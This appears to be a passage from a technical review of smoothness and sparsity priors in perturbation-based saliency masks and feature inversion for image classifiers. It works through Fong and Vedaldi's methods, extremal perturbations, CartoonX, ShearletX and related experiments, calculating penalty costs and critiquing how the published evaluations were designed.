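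The starting disc is a kind of prior because it favours a single compact region near the centre. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for "Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks"*, noted that the 2017 masks consistently form one connected piece, even when the image contains several objects of the same class. They attributed this to the smoothness penalty, though the disc may also have contributed.

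### The argument from normal operating conditions

Fong and Vedaldi treat an explanation as a predictive rule, so they can search for a good one much as one trains a model. In their general framework, they penalise complicated rules to help the chosen rule hold beyond the examples used to find it, and to make it simple "and thus, hopefully, more interpretable".

Fong and Vedaldi want the rule to describe the network "under normal operating conditions", so the changes made to the photograph should resemble natural ones. A search that lowers the score by any available means is very likely to find artefacts. A mask fitted to an artefact represents one peculiar edit, and we learn little from it about natural changes. They therefore argue for smooth masks, whose simple, regular structure, they say, "cannot be co-adapted to artifacts".

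Fong and Vedaldi concede that artefacts are informative, since they explain part of the network's behaviour, and call them an interesting problem in their own right. The case for suppressing them therefore depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to know how an attacker could fool the network should study the swirls on the cup rather than suppress them.

The weak step is the inference that a mask with a simple structure makes natural changes to the image. Fong and Vedaldi give no proof that a smooth mask cannot exploit an odd response, and they note that some artefacts don't look unnatural. Natural changes can also be intricate, as when a branch in front of a bird hides a thin, irregular region. Fong and Vedaldi describe all three kinds of removal, including blur, as proxies, because they cannot rerun the process that produced the photograph. Covert and colleagues argue that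 the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability is to average over what the missing part could contain, given the rest of the input. A blurred patch is a single guess, though probably a more plausible one than a grey patch or static.

### Tests on ImageNet

If a mask is a rule about the network, it should predict the effect of edits that the search did not use. Fong and Vedaldi tested this on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They blurred each finished mask further and thresholded it to get a region with hard edges. They replaced that region with a constant colour, noise or a blur. As they raised the threshold, the region grew and the probability fell quickly for all three replacements.

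This is good evidence that the masks do not depend on delicate shading or on one kind of removal. It is weaker evidence that they cover the right regions, because removing enough of a photograph will destroy almost any prediction. The paper does not compare the masks with other regions of the same area, such as a central disc, or with masks optimised without the TV penalty.

They also tested how small a region each saliency method needs to lower the classifier's score. They thresholded each map, drew the tightest rectangle around what remained, and blurred the photograph inside it. On average, the optimised masks needed smaller rectangles than six other methods to lower the score by 80%, 90%, 95% or 99%. The comparison favours their method in two ways. The masks are optimised to suppress GoogLeNet's prediction by blurring a small region, and the test measures nearly the same thing on the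 same network. Compact maps also have an advantage, whether or not they are faithful. Two patches of 10 by 10 pixels in opposite corners cover only 200 pixels, but the tightest rectangle around them is the whole picture.

Two smaller checks test the masks more directly. In a photograph that GoogLeNet classified as chocolate sauce with a probability of 0.610, the mask unexpectedly selected a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box around each by hand. Blurring the jar lowered the probability to 0.351, and blurring the spoon lowered it to 0.015. Some of ImageNet's other pictures of chocolate sauce, when they looked, seemed to contain more spoons than jars. In a photograph of a pickup truck, blurring the area that their mask selected lowered the probability from 0.717 to 0.018. Blurring the rear bumper, which a competing method had highlighted, raised it to 0.850. These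 edits do not depend on the shape of the mask, so they support the masks' faithfulness, but only for two photographs that Fong and Vedaldi chose.

In a larger experiment, Fong and Vedaldi compared the mask values around animals' eyes and feet in 3,558 photographs. On average, the masks removed the eyes more than the feet in all 76 animal classes. Values around the feet ranged from 1.07 times those around the eyes for bison to 3.82 times for tigers. GoogLeNet may well rely on faces, but the prior could also partly explain the result. The search starts from a disc at the centre and penalises intricate outlines, while feet are often thin and near the edge of the animal. The experiment did not control for position or size.

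The last of these tests used adversarial examples. Masks optimised on them looked abnormal, and a second network trained on such masks distinguished adversarial photographs from clean ones 93.6% of the time. When Fong and Vedaldi applied the masks to the adversarial photographs, the first network returned to its original prediction in 40.64% of 5,000 cases. The smoothness prior evidently does not hide every effect of fine adversarial patterns, at least when the pattern is already in the photograph. Part of the recovery may come from the blur, which erases such patterns wherever it falls, and the paper does not report the effect of the same amount of blur elsewhere in the picture.

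### The pointing game and very small objects

In the pointing game, a method scores a hit if the highest point of its map lies on an object of the named class. Fong and Vedaldi tested their method this way on 20,721 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that often contain several objects. They did not expect it to do especially well, because the deletion game searches for the smallest region that matters, which may be only part of the object or something beside it.

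| Method | Hits, all images (%) | Hits, difficult images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 27.93 | 17.86 |
| Gradient map | 36.40 | 28.21 |
| Optimised mask | 37.49 | 30.64 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.10 | 30.59 |
| Sliding grey square | 44.50 | 36.45 |
| Sliding blurred disc | 45.41 | 37.45 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 50.95 | 41.99 |

An image counts as difficult if it contains at least two classes of object and the named class covers less than a quarter of the picture. Grad-CAM combines the channels of a late layer, weighted by their gradients. Contrastive excitation backprop passes a signal for the class back through the layers and subtracts a contrasting signal.

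The sliding disc is the most informative comparison. This method removes a soft-edged, blurred disc 35 pixels across at one position after another and records how far the score falls. It uses no optimised mask or TV penalty, yet it beat the optimised mask by about eight points. Fong and Vedaldi take this as support for the blur and for the search for small regions, "even if our implementation struggles on this task". The result also suggests that the difficulty lies in the optimised mask, including its penalties, rather than in removing parts of the image.

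Fong and Vedaldi noticed that the method did not produce useful maps for very small objects, and they attributed this to the sparsity and TV penalties. That fits the bias against small features in the theory of total variation. However, their observation was an impression from looking at the results, and they add in the supplement that the masks did surprisingly well on some very small traffic lights. The coarse mask is another possible cause. When a single cell of the 28-by-28 mask is fully set to removal, enlargement and blur leave only about 30% removal at its centre. Removing a point almost completely takes a block of about three by three cells, or 24 pixels across. A small object may therefore be hard to isolate at any penalty weight.

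### The missing comparison

Neither the paper nor its supplement includes an ablation that removes only the TV penalty. Fong and Vedaldi introduced the penalty together with the coarse mask and the jitter, and they recommended the blur for similar reasons. Their results therefore cannot show that the TV penalty prevents artefacts, makes the masks transfer to other kinds of removal, or causes the failures on small objects.

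The supplement compares two settings. For the pointing game and a test of drawing boxes around objects, Fong and Vedaldi raised the sparsity weight to $10^{-3}$, lowered $\beta$ from 3 to 2 and minimised the scores of the top five classes. They changed the two penalty settings to get "sharper, less coarsely smoothed masks". The lower exponent penalises sharp edges less relative to gradual slopes. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the new settings reduced the error in drawing boxes by 2.8 to 4.4 percentage points, depending on how they thresholded the masks. The masks with sharper edges located objects better, but three things changed at once, and locating an object is not the same as explaining a prediction.

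The supplement gives pointing-game figures of 36.40% and 28.21% for the default settings. The main paper gives the same two figures for the gradient map, so one pair may be a copying error.

Another set of masks in the supplement could have tested the TV penalty more cleanly. These masks cover the activations of a layer inside the network, with no enlargement, blur or jitter, and a constant value replaces whatever is removed. The TV penalty is then the only smoothness prior apart from the coarseness of the layer's own grid. But Fong and Vedaldi show only a few examples, at one setting per layer, and none without the penalty. They also had to change the weights a great deal between layers. In AlexNet, an older classifier, the smoothness weight was 100 times the sparsity weight for a 27 by 27 grid, but only a tenth of it for a 6 by 6 grid. The default weights therefore suit one mask size and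 have no general justification.

Later programs under the same name often use a different prior. In *PyTorch implementation of Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, jacobgil (2017) mixes the photograph with a single blurred copy, because varying the blur at every pixel was too slow, and adds random noise at each step. At a mask value of 0.5, this leaves fine detail at half contrast, whereas the original method would erase it. In the accompanying notes, jacobgil credits the coarse mask with preventing overfitting to the network's noise and describes the TV penalty only as a way to make the mask smooth. Another reimplementation, trw, has default weights of 0.01 for sparsity and 0.2 for smoothness, so the smoothness weight is 20 times the sparsity weight, compared with 100 times in the paper. Its search takes 150 steps instead of 300. A benchmark that uses either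 program therefore tests a slightly different method from the one Fong and Vedaldi described.

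## Sparsity against smoothness in saliency masks

In the deletion objective of Fong and Vedaldi, the sparsity penalty grows with the area a mask removes, and the TV penalty on a hard-edged mask grows with the length of its outline. A mask that covers scattered evidence removes little area but has a long outline, so the weights on the two penalties determine whether a mask can show that evidence.

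### The cost of a mask at the 2017 settings

The penalties below are calculated from the paper's default settings and do not appear in the paper. The grid has 28 by 28 cells, the sparsity weight is $10^{-4}$, the smoothness weight is $10^{-2}$, and $\beta = 3$. Each fully removed cell adds 0.0001 for area, and each side it shares with a fully kept cell adds 0.01.

| What the mask removes | Sparsity cost | TV cost | Total |
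|---|---|---|---|
| One isolated cell | 0.0001 | 0.04 | 0.0401 |
| 100 isolated cells | 0.01 | 4.00 | 4.01 |
| One 10 by 10 block, hard edge | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| The same block, edge fading over four steps | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.050 |
| The whole picture | 0.078 | 0 | 0.078 |
| 100 isolated cells, each dimmed by 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

The search minimises a probability, which can fall by at most 1. Removing 100 isolated cells adds a penalty of 4.01, so a mask that does this scores worse than one that removes nothing, even if those cells hold everything the network uses. Removing 100 cells in one block adds a penalty of only 0.41. At these settings, the method therefore cannot select a mask that completely removes evidence scattered this widely.

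The actual limit on a mask's total penalty is much lower than 1. A mask that removes the whole picture has no outline, and its penalties total only 0.078. If the network gives the fully blurred photograph a probability near zero, this mask scores better than every mask with a total penalty above 0.078, including two isolated cells (0.080) and the hard-edged block. The block can stay below the limit only with a soft edge, because cubing the differences makes the penalty for gradual changes small.

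This may help explain why the method struggled with very small objects. Removing a single point takes a block of about 3 by 3 cells. With a hard edge, that block has a penalty of 0.12, more than the penalty for removing the whole picture. If the edge fades over four steps, the penalty drops to 0.019, but the spot then covers 9 by 9 cells, or 72 by 72 pixels. Five non-overlapping spots of this kind again have a higher total penalty than removing everything.

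The exponent also makes the penalty small for faint patterns. Dimming 100 isolated cells by 0.1 adds a total penalty of 0.005, about an eighth of the penalty for removing one isolated cell. With $\beta = 1$, the same pattern would add 0.40. Even dimming every second cell by 0.1, in a checkerboard over the entire grid, adds only 0.019 at $\beta = 3$. Faint patterns can matter because a mask value of 0.9 at full resolution already erases the finest texture.

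The coarse mask and the jitter have to stop these patterns. Enlarging and blurring the mask reduces an isolated cell's dimming at its centre from 0.1 to about 0.03. That corresponds to a blur 0.3 pixels wide, which barely changes the photograph. Jitter is less effective at the scale of the grid than at that of single pixels, because a 3-pixel shift is less than half the width of an 8-pixel cell.

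### Raising and lowering the weights

Without a TV term, the penalty is 0.01 whether the 100 cells are scattered or form a block, so the optimisation can select whichever cells lower the score most. On a fine grid, this typically produces speckle.

Raising the smoothness weight merges separate pieces. Two hard-edged 5 by 5 blocks with a one-cell gap between them have 40 sides of outline. Filling the five cells of the gap leaves 32 sides, which at the default weights lowers the outline penalty by 0.08 and raises the area penalty by 0.0005. In the deletion game, removing a little more of the picture seldom raises the score, so the pieces tend to merge even if the area between them does not affect the network's output. At ten times the default smoothness weight, the soft-edged 10 by 10 block has a penalty of 0.34, and removing the whole picture again gives a lower penalty.

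The sparsity weight keeps the mask from covering everything. At zero, removing the whole picture adds no penalty. As the weight rises, the removed region shrinks, because removing the outermost cells no longer lowers the probability enough to offset the penalty on their area. Above about 0.0013 (1/784), the penalty for removing the whole picture exceeds any possible fall in probability. If the weight is higher still, this is true of any removal, and the mask is empty. In the preservation game, a very high sparsity weight produces a mask that keeps nothing.

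This arithmetic describes the best possible mask, but a gradient search may not find it, so the starting mask also matters. *SAM* (2020) argues that a circular starting mask is strongly biased towards ImageNet, where most photographs centre on an object, and may not suit other collections. The paper also reports that the masks were less sensitive to settings such as the blur radius and the number of steps when the classifier was robust. The sensitivity therefore comes partly from the network. Later methods such as I-GOS and iGOS++ still minimise a weighted sum of this kind.

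### Extremal perturbations

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, criticise the 2017 objective because the network's response, the mask's area and its smoothness "are not commensurate". Nothing in the problem determines how much probability should count as equal to one unit of the mask's outline. Different weights give different masks, and there is no clear way to compare them.

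Their alternative is to fix the area and the smoothness in advance and optimise only the response. In the preservation game, for a photograph with $N$ pixels and an area fraction $a$, the mask is

$$m_a = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M},\; \lVert m \rVert_1 = aN} f_c(P(x_0; m))$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of sufficiently smooth masks. They compute this mask for several areas and choose the smallest area at which the score reaches a threshold $f_0$:

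$$a^* = \min\{a : f_c(P(x_0; m_a)) \ge f_0\}$$

The mask at $a^*$ is called extremal because no smaller mask in the set reaches the threshold. This claim covers a whole family of masks, so it is more informative than one successful edit. In practice, it holds only to the extent that the search finds the true maximum at each area. The standard run also tries only six areas (5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), so $a^*$ is a coarse estimate.

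To enforce the area, the program sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and penalises their squared distance from a target list of $(1-a)N$ zeros followed by $aN$ ones. For a mask with values 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2 and a target area of one half, the sorted list is 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, the target is 0, 0, 1, 1, and the penalty is 0.22. An L1 penalty is the same for four values of 0.5 as for two zeros and two ones, because both sum to 2, but the sorted penalty is 1 for the first mask and 0 for the second. The sorted penalty therefore also pushes values towards 0 and 1.

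This penalty also has a weight, which Fong and colleagues set to 300 and double twice during the 1,600 steps. They argue that at such high values the area is nearly exact, so the weight has little influence on the result.

For smoothness, the search adjusts a small auxiliary mask $\bar m$ and spreads it with a kernel $k$. An ordinary blur takes a weighted average, so an isolated 1 in $\bar m$ ends up well below 1. Fong and colleagues use a max-convolution instead:

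$$m(u) = \max_v \; k(u - v)\,\bar m(v)$$

If $k(0) = 1$, then every 1 in $\bar m$ stays a 1 in $m$. They also prove that if the kernel changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance (it is Lipschitz continuous with constant $K$), so does the mask. This holds because $\bar m(v)$ is at most 1, so each term inside the maximum changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, and a maximum cannot change faster than its fastest-changing term.

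Their kernel is flat near the centre and then decays smoothly, following $\exp(-\max(0, z-1)^2/4)$ at distance $z$. The paper omits the minus sign, but without it the kernel would grow with distance. The kernel's steepest slope is about 0.43, so a mask needs at least 2.3 units of distance to fall from 1 to 0. A true maximum passes the gradient back to only one position, so the program replaces it with a weighted average that strongly favours the largest terms. With this average, the guarantee holds only approximately.

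### What the extremal masks found

In a photograph of a porcupine, a mask that kept about 15% of the picture scored higher than the whole photograph. Blurring a region covering about 20% of the picture lowered the score roughly as much as blurring all of it. The small region might have scored higher because the mask removed distracting evidence or because it artificially strengthened the response, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

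Fong and colleagues also checked whether, for areas below $a^*$, larger masks always scored at least as high as smaller ones. This held for 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images, and they conclude that networks mostly accumulate evidence monotonically. The test is fairly easy to pass, because a larger mask can usually keep the best small region and add the least harmful surroundings, so the best score should seldom fall. With the six standard areas, any image with an $a^*$ of 5% or 10% also passes automatically, because it has fewer than two smaller areas to compare. The paper does not report how many such images there were.

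For the pointing game, they added up the masks for four small areas and smoothed the sum with a Gaussian filter. They tested on COCO and PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 object classes. The table gives the percentage of hits over all images.

| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
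| Gradient map | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 79.9 | 90.7 | 49.7 | 58.5 |
| RISE (averages many random masks) | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

Extremal perturbations came first in one column and second or third in the others. Fong and colleagues note that the 2017 masks were not competitive on this benchmark, but those results came from a different network, GoogLeNet, so the improvement has several possible causes.

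When Fong and colleagues progressively replaced VGG16's weights with random ones, the masks changed significantly. This is a better sign of faithfulness, because a mask determined entirely by the prior and the photograph would have stayed the same. But the test cannot show that the mask for the trained network is right.

Fong and colleagues also used the area constraint without imposing smoothness, on the 528 channels of a GoogLeNet layer, which have no spatial order and so no neighbours to smooth over. In one example, 25 channels were enough to match the original class score. To show what those channels represent, they optimised an image to reproduce only those channels' activations and compared it with an image made from all the channels. A small set of channels can therefore be chosen without a smoothness prior, but the images of those channels still depend on the prior used in the inversion.

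### What the fixed kernel still assumes

Fong and colleagues write that their changes "remove all tunable hyper-parameters from the optimization problem". Their method no longer requires balancing smoothness against the score, but someone still has to choose the kernel, whose width sets the size of the smallest spot a mask can keep. If that spot covers 100 pixels, a 5% mask on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 2,500 pixels, has room for only 25 separate spots, however small the evidence in each one is.

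A fixed kernel is stricter than a TV penalty in one respect. It limits how fine the mask's detail can be however strong the evidence, whereas a TV penalty allows an intricate mask if the evidence for it is strong enough.

Above that size, the ideal formulation disadvantages scattered evidence less, because it penalises two distant regions no more than one region of the same total area. The sorted penalty partly undoes this, because a smooth mask must pass through intermediate values along its outline and the target list has none. If the mask falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 across a band $w$ pixels wide, the average squared mismatch in the band is 1/12, so each pixel of outline adds about $w/12$ to the penalty. A heavy weight on the area constraint therefore still favours short outlines. The paper does not discuss this effect or measure how much it changes the masks.

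The fixed kernel therefore sets the scale of the smoothness assumption but does not remove it. The choice of areas also depends on what the user expects to find. Fong and colleagues used smaller areas for COCO because its objects are smaller. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every method for dividing a prediction among input features makes assumptions, and that studies should report them with the results. This advice also suits masks, although they do not divide a prediction into parts that add up.

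### Sparsity in wavelets instead of pixels

Another approach keeps the sparsity penalty, drops the smoothness penalty and changes what the mask selects. *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) introduced CartoonX, which places the mask on wavelet coefficients. A wavelet is a small oscillating pattern with a particular position, orientation and scale. A wavelet transform represents an image as coarse averages plus details at finer and finer scales, with one coefficient for each component.

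The mask multiplies each coefficient by a value from 0 to 1. The program replaces whatever it removes with random noise that matches the mean and spread of the coefficients at that scale. The objective has only two terms, the average change in the network's output and an L1 penalty on the mask.

Sparsity in wavelet coefficients favours images made of smooth regions with a few edges. With five scales of Haar wavelets, the simplest kind, one coefficient sets the average brightness of a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, while a pixel mask needs 1,024 values to keep it. The finest details of the same patch take 768 coefficients, so keeping a large flat area requires far fewer coefficients than keeping its full texture. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) contrasts the results with the rough, jittery ones from sparse pixel masks.

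Unlike the TV penalty, the wavelet penalty is the same for a given number of selected fine details whether they are scattered or together. Kolek and colleagues infer that any fine detail left in the explanation must be important to the classifier. That follows only if the search has found a good minimum and the detail is not itself an artefact.

For 100 random ImageNet photographs, Kolek and colleagues kept the highest-ranked coefficients and randomised the rest. When they kept few coefficients, CartoonX changed the network's output less than the pixel-based methods did. But one coarse wavelet coefficient can describe a much larger area than one pixel, so keeping equal numbers of each does not preserve equal amounts of the image. Kolek and colleagues answer that randomly chosen wavelet coefficients were not inherently better than random pixels. However, about three quarters of all wavelet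 coefficients describe the finest scale, so a random selection includes few coarse ones. Keeping the coarsest coefficients first would be a harder baseline to beat.

The method needs no smoothness weight, and its results varied less with the sparsity weight than those of the equivalent pixel mask. The choice of wavelet now acts as the prior. Most wavelets that Kolek and colleagues tried gave consistent explanations, but Haar wavelets produced images built of large squares, which clearly came from the method, not the network. They also show failures that nobody could interpret, and note that the network may have used grounds that make no sense to people.

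### Shearlets and a measure of artificial edges

*Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) argues against smooth pixel masks. The pattern a classifier uses often overlaps with patterns it ignores, and a smooth mask has to keep or remove them together. In a photograph of a child playing a harp, a smooth mask cannot follow the harp closely enough to leave out the child. The paper's method, ShearletX, kept the harp without the child, which suggests that the network did not need the child to classify the image.

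Shearlets resemble wavelets but are elongated and come in many orientations, so they describe edges with fewer coefficients. For a photograph of 256 by 256 pixels, the transform gives 49 coefficients per pixel in each colour, and a mask shared by the three colours has about 3.2 million values. ShearletX maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f_c(\text{masked image with noise})\big] - \lambda_1 \lVert m \rVert_1 - \lambda_2 \lVert \text{masked image} \rVert_1$$

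The last term penalises brightness left in the picture, which removes the blurry areas that CartoonX often leaves. Adding the same term to CartoonX gives a variant called WaveletX.

With no smoothness penalty on the mask, something else must prevent artefacts. Kolek and colleagues treat artefacts as artificial edges, meaning edges that are in the explanation but not in the photograph. They present a theorem that masking shearlet coefficients cannot create such edges in a continuous image. Where the image is smooth in some direction, its coefficients shrink extremely fast as the scale becomes finer. Masking multiplies them by numbers no larger than 1, which cannot slow this decay, so the image remains smooth there.

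The published proof assumes that transforming the masked image gives back the masked coefficients. With 49 coefficients per pixel this is generally false, because most lists of coefficients are not the transform of any image. The conclusion may still be true, but the proof needs another step. The corresponding theorem for wavelets avoids this problem because it uses a basis with no redundancy. Both theorems describe the displayed explanation, not the version with added noise that the network receives during the search.

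To test the claim on real images, Kolek and colleagues define a hallucination score:

$$\text{HS} = \frac{\text{number of edge pixels in the explanation but not in the photograph}}{\text{number of edge pixels in the photograph}}$$

They computed it for 500 random ImageNet photographs and a ResNet18 classifier. Unconstrained pixel masks scored extremely high, and one produced an artificial barn in a photograph of a barn. Smooth masks made by the 2019 method scored almost zero. ShearletX and WaveletX scored moderately higher than the smooth masks on average, but their highest scores were far below those of the unconstrained masks. This is good evidence that smoothness constraints suppress new edges, and that masks can suppress them without being smooth.

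A second measure divides the fraction of the class probability a mask retains by the fraction of the image's information it retains. ShearletX scored higher than the smooth masks under all three definitions of information that Kolek and colleagues tried. However, a high score alone does not identify a faithful explanation. The measure is a ratio, so a mask that keeps 90% of the probability with 20% of the information scores 4.5, the same as one that keeps 45% with 10%. Unconstrained pixel masks also had the highest score when entropy was the measure of information.

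The hallucination score also misses some possible artefacts. A mask can keep real edges from several objects and remove others, so that the remaining edges form a shape that was not in the image. Kolek and colleagues show a photograph of hangers that a network misclassified as a crab, and ShearletX displays a crab-like pattern made from the hangers. The network may have detected this pattern, or the search may have assembled it to raise the crab score. The hallucination score would be low in both cases. ShearletX is also slow, taking 54 seconds per image in one test, compared with 12 for the smooth mask and 8 for WaveletX.

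### Pixel masks with filtered gradients

Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, keep a separate mask value for every pixel and colour, with no smoothing at all. Removed values become the average colour of the training data. To prevent artefacts, they restrict the effect of the mask inside the network. If $h(x_0)$ is a unit's activation on the original photograph and $h(e)$ its activation on the masked one, then for a unit with a non-negative original activation they require

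$$0 \le h(e) \le h(x_0)$$

The mask may weaken a feature that the network detected at some position, but must not create or strengthen one there. This rule applies to every layer except the final classification layer. During back-propagation, the program sets the gradient through a unit to zero whenever the unit's activation is outside these limits. The forward pass does not change, so the network being explained is still the original one. The filter only stops the search from using a unit that has crossed the limits, so activations can still cross them.

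Wagner and colleagues tested this defence on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each one, they asked for an explanation of the class that the network considered least likely, which had essentially no evidence in the picture. The search started from a fully removed image and restored parts of it, with no sparsity penalty. Without the defence, it produced a picture that the network assigned to the wrong class 100% of the time for all four networks. With the defence, the rate was 0.2% for VGG16 and zero for AlexNet, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet.

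A smoothness prior is therefore not the only way to prevent a mask from showing false evidence for an absent class. The rule is also more closely related to faithfulness than smoothness is, because it depends on the network's response to the original photograph rather than the mask's appearance. But a class with no evidence is an easy case, and the test does not show that the mask selects the right pixels for a class that is present. Another search could also find artefacts that the filter hides from this one.

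They also ran a deletion test, measuring the area under the curve of the class probability as pixels were removed, where lower is better. Their masks scored 0.064 for both ResNet50 and VGG16, while the best competitor, RISE, scored 0.108 and 0.098. The competing methods all produced coarse maps, so fine resolution probably explains much of the gap. When single pixels are missing, the test also cannot distinguish the loss of real evidence from the network's reaction to the holes.

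Two further results do not depend on that test. In the explanations of VGG16's predictions, school buses kept their yellow colour, while minivans mostly kept their edges. When Wagner and colleagues swapped the colour channels of the photographs, the network still recognised 83.3% of the minivans but only 8.3% of the school buses, as the explanations had suggested. The sample was only 21 minivans and 42 buses, but the swap test does not depend on the mask. A mask with one value per pixel could not have shown this difference between colour and edges.

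The other result concerns small features, where smooth masks are weakest. Wagner and colleagues used masks to explain a network that detects diabetic eye disease, and compared them with lesions that experts marked in 89 photographs of the retina. For small red dots, which cover only a few pixels, the masks detected the lesions with a sensitivity of 86.0% when a detection required 50% overlap. An earlier method based on coarse activation maps had a sensitivity of 50%. The experts marked where the disease is visible, which may differ from what the network uses, and sensitivity is unaffected by false alarms. Still, a method that rules out small regions could not have found most of these dots.

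The masks for ResNet50 also contained a fine grid pattern, mostly on the object but partly outside it. Wagner and colleagues do not settle its cause, which may be pooling or striding rather than anything in the photograph. Their filter does not remove the pattern, whereas a TV penalty would.

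## Experiments that vary the prior on recovered images

Researchers can keep the network and the target fixed and change only the prior, so any consistent change in the pictures comes from the prior. Mahendran and Vedaldi did this in their first paper on inversion. They inverted 100 ImageNet photographs that an AlexNet-type classifier had not trained on, from each of the classifier's 20 layers, using smoothness weights of 0.5, 5 and 50 and keeping $\beta = 2$ throughout.

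### The inversion sweep

The error is the distance between the representations of the recovered image and the original photograph, divided by the average distance between the representations of two of the photographs. An error of 100% would mean that the recovered image was as far from its original as one photograph typically is from another.

| Layer | Error at weight 0.5 (%) | Error at weight 5 (%) | Error at weight 50 (%) | Weight they chose |
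|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 10.0 | 20.2 | 40.8 | 0.5 |
| Fourth convolution | 14.9 | 13.3 | 23.3 | 5 |
| Fifth convolution | 12.6 | 15.4 | 25.7 | 50 |
| First fully connected layer | 12.4 | 14.2 | 18.6 | 50 |
| Last layer (class scores) | 5.3 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 50 |

At the first layer, raising the weight a hundredfold quadrupled the error. At the last layer, the same increase added only 3.2 percentage points.

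The difference comes from how tightly each layer constrains the image. The first layer applies 96 filters at 55 by 55 positions, which gives 290,400 numbers for an image of 154,587 pixel values. These numbers almost determine the image, and many of the filters respond to edges, so smoothing the edges greatly changes the representation. The last layer gives only 1,000 numbers, and many images produce the same ones, so the penalty can select a smooth image with little loss of accuracy.

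With a much lower penalty weight, Mahendran and Vedaldi still obtained very accurate inversions, but the images barely resembled natural ones. They took this to confirm that these networks have "strong non-natural confounders". Low error in a deep layer therefore doesn't indicate that an image is natural. Neither fine detail nor recognisable shapes are necessary to produce the scores, since the smooth inversions lack the first and the unnatural ones lack the second.

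A recognisable inversion is still informative. When Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted the deepest layers' representation of a flamingo photograph, they got several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes. Those shapes must have come from the representation, because the search starts from random noise and a smoothness penalty contains no information about flamingos.

Mahendran and Vedaldi describe the inversions as growing fuzzier with depth and infer that the deepest layers capture "just a sketch of the objects". But they also increased the weight of the total-variation penalty with depth, from 0.5 for the first six layers to 5 for the next six and 50 for the last eight, so some of the growing fuzziness comes from the penalty. The small rise in error at the last layer is better evidence for their claim than the look of the pictures.

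They chose these weights partly by eye, and at each of the last eight layers the chosen weight gave the highest error of the three. At the fifth convolution, its error was twice that of the lowest weight.

In some middle layers, such as the fourth convolution, a heavier penalty lowered the error. If the search always found the best image, this should rarely happen, because a heavier penalty leaves less room for matching the representation. The search at the lowest weight probably stopped short of the best image, and the penalty made the problem easier to solve. A smoothness prior can therefore improve an inversion's accuracy as well as its appearance, at least when the search is imperfect.

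Comparisons between pictures made with the same prior are safer. The classifier has two groups of channels that stay separate through its early layers. Inversions from one group showed mainly coarse colour, and inversions from the other showed mainly fine changes in brightness. Both used the same penalty, so the difference comes from the network. In their later paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi similarly attribute large green areas in some deep inversions to the networks, because their prior treats all colour channels equally.

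Mahendran and Vedaldi also reconstructed photographs from only the central 5 by 5 positions of a layer. The penalty flattened the parts of the image that did not contribute, and the region that remained was sometimes much smaller than the area those positions can receive input from. They concluded that the units effectively depend on a smaller area. However, the penalty also flattens parts that contribute only weakly, so the apparent size of this area depends on the penalty's weight.

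### Gradient statistics, class labels and 13 volunteers

In the 2016 paper, a constant $C$ multiplies the network's term in the objective, so a small $C$ means strong regularisation. Changing $C$ changes the weight of that term relative to both the TV penalty and the penalty on extreme pixel values, so the results do not isolate the effect of TV. As in the earlier sweep, strong regularisation made inversions of AlexNet's early layers much less accurate but had little or no effect on those of the deep layers.

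Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted each of 24 photographs from 24 random starting images, and found that the error varied little between starts except at the strongest regularisation. Differences between the recovered images therefore mostly reflect real ambiguity in the representation, not failed searches. They also checked whether the network gave the recovered image the same class as the original. With a suitable $C$ it did so more than 80% of the time in most cases, even for some deep inversions that looked very odd. The remaining error therefore seldom changes the predicted class, but this result gives no reason to prefer a natural-looking image to an odd one.

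They measured naturalness by comparing the histogram of brightness gradients in each original photograph with that of its inversion. Weak regularisation gave the closest match for early layers, and stronger regularisation for intermediate ones. The setting made little difference at the deepest layers. The test is partly circular, because the TV penalty acts directly on brightness gradients. It also ignores where the gradients are, so a scrambled picture can match perfectly.

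As a last check, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a small human study. They inverted 25 photographs from four layers of AlexNet: two early or intermediate layers, the last pooling layer and the class scores. They made each inversion with no, weak ($C = 100$) and strong ($C = 1$) regularisation. Thirteen people unfamiliar with this line of research, or with computer vision at all, saw two of the three versions at a time and chose the one "whose content is more easily understood". Each person's first five choices did not count.

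At every layer, the participants preferred at least a little regularisation to none, and for very deep layers they much preferred the strong setting. The representation constrains the image least at those layers, so the prior has the most influence on the picture there.

The study measures readability. Participants did not have to work out what the network responded to, so they could have preferred a picture that hid half of what the network used. The study also compared pictures made with both penalties to pictures made with neither, so it cannot show how much of the preference was due to TV.

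### Blurring, jitter and frequency scaling

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert compared a wider range of priors by eye in *Feature Visualization*. They group TV penalties with blurring because both suppress high frequencies, and object that both also discourage real edges. A bilateral filter preserves edges slightly better because it averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar brightness.

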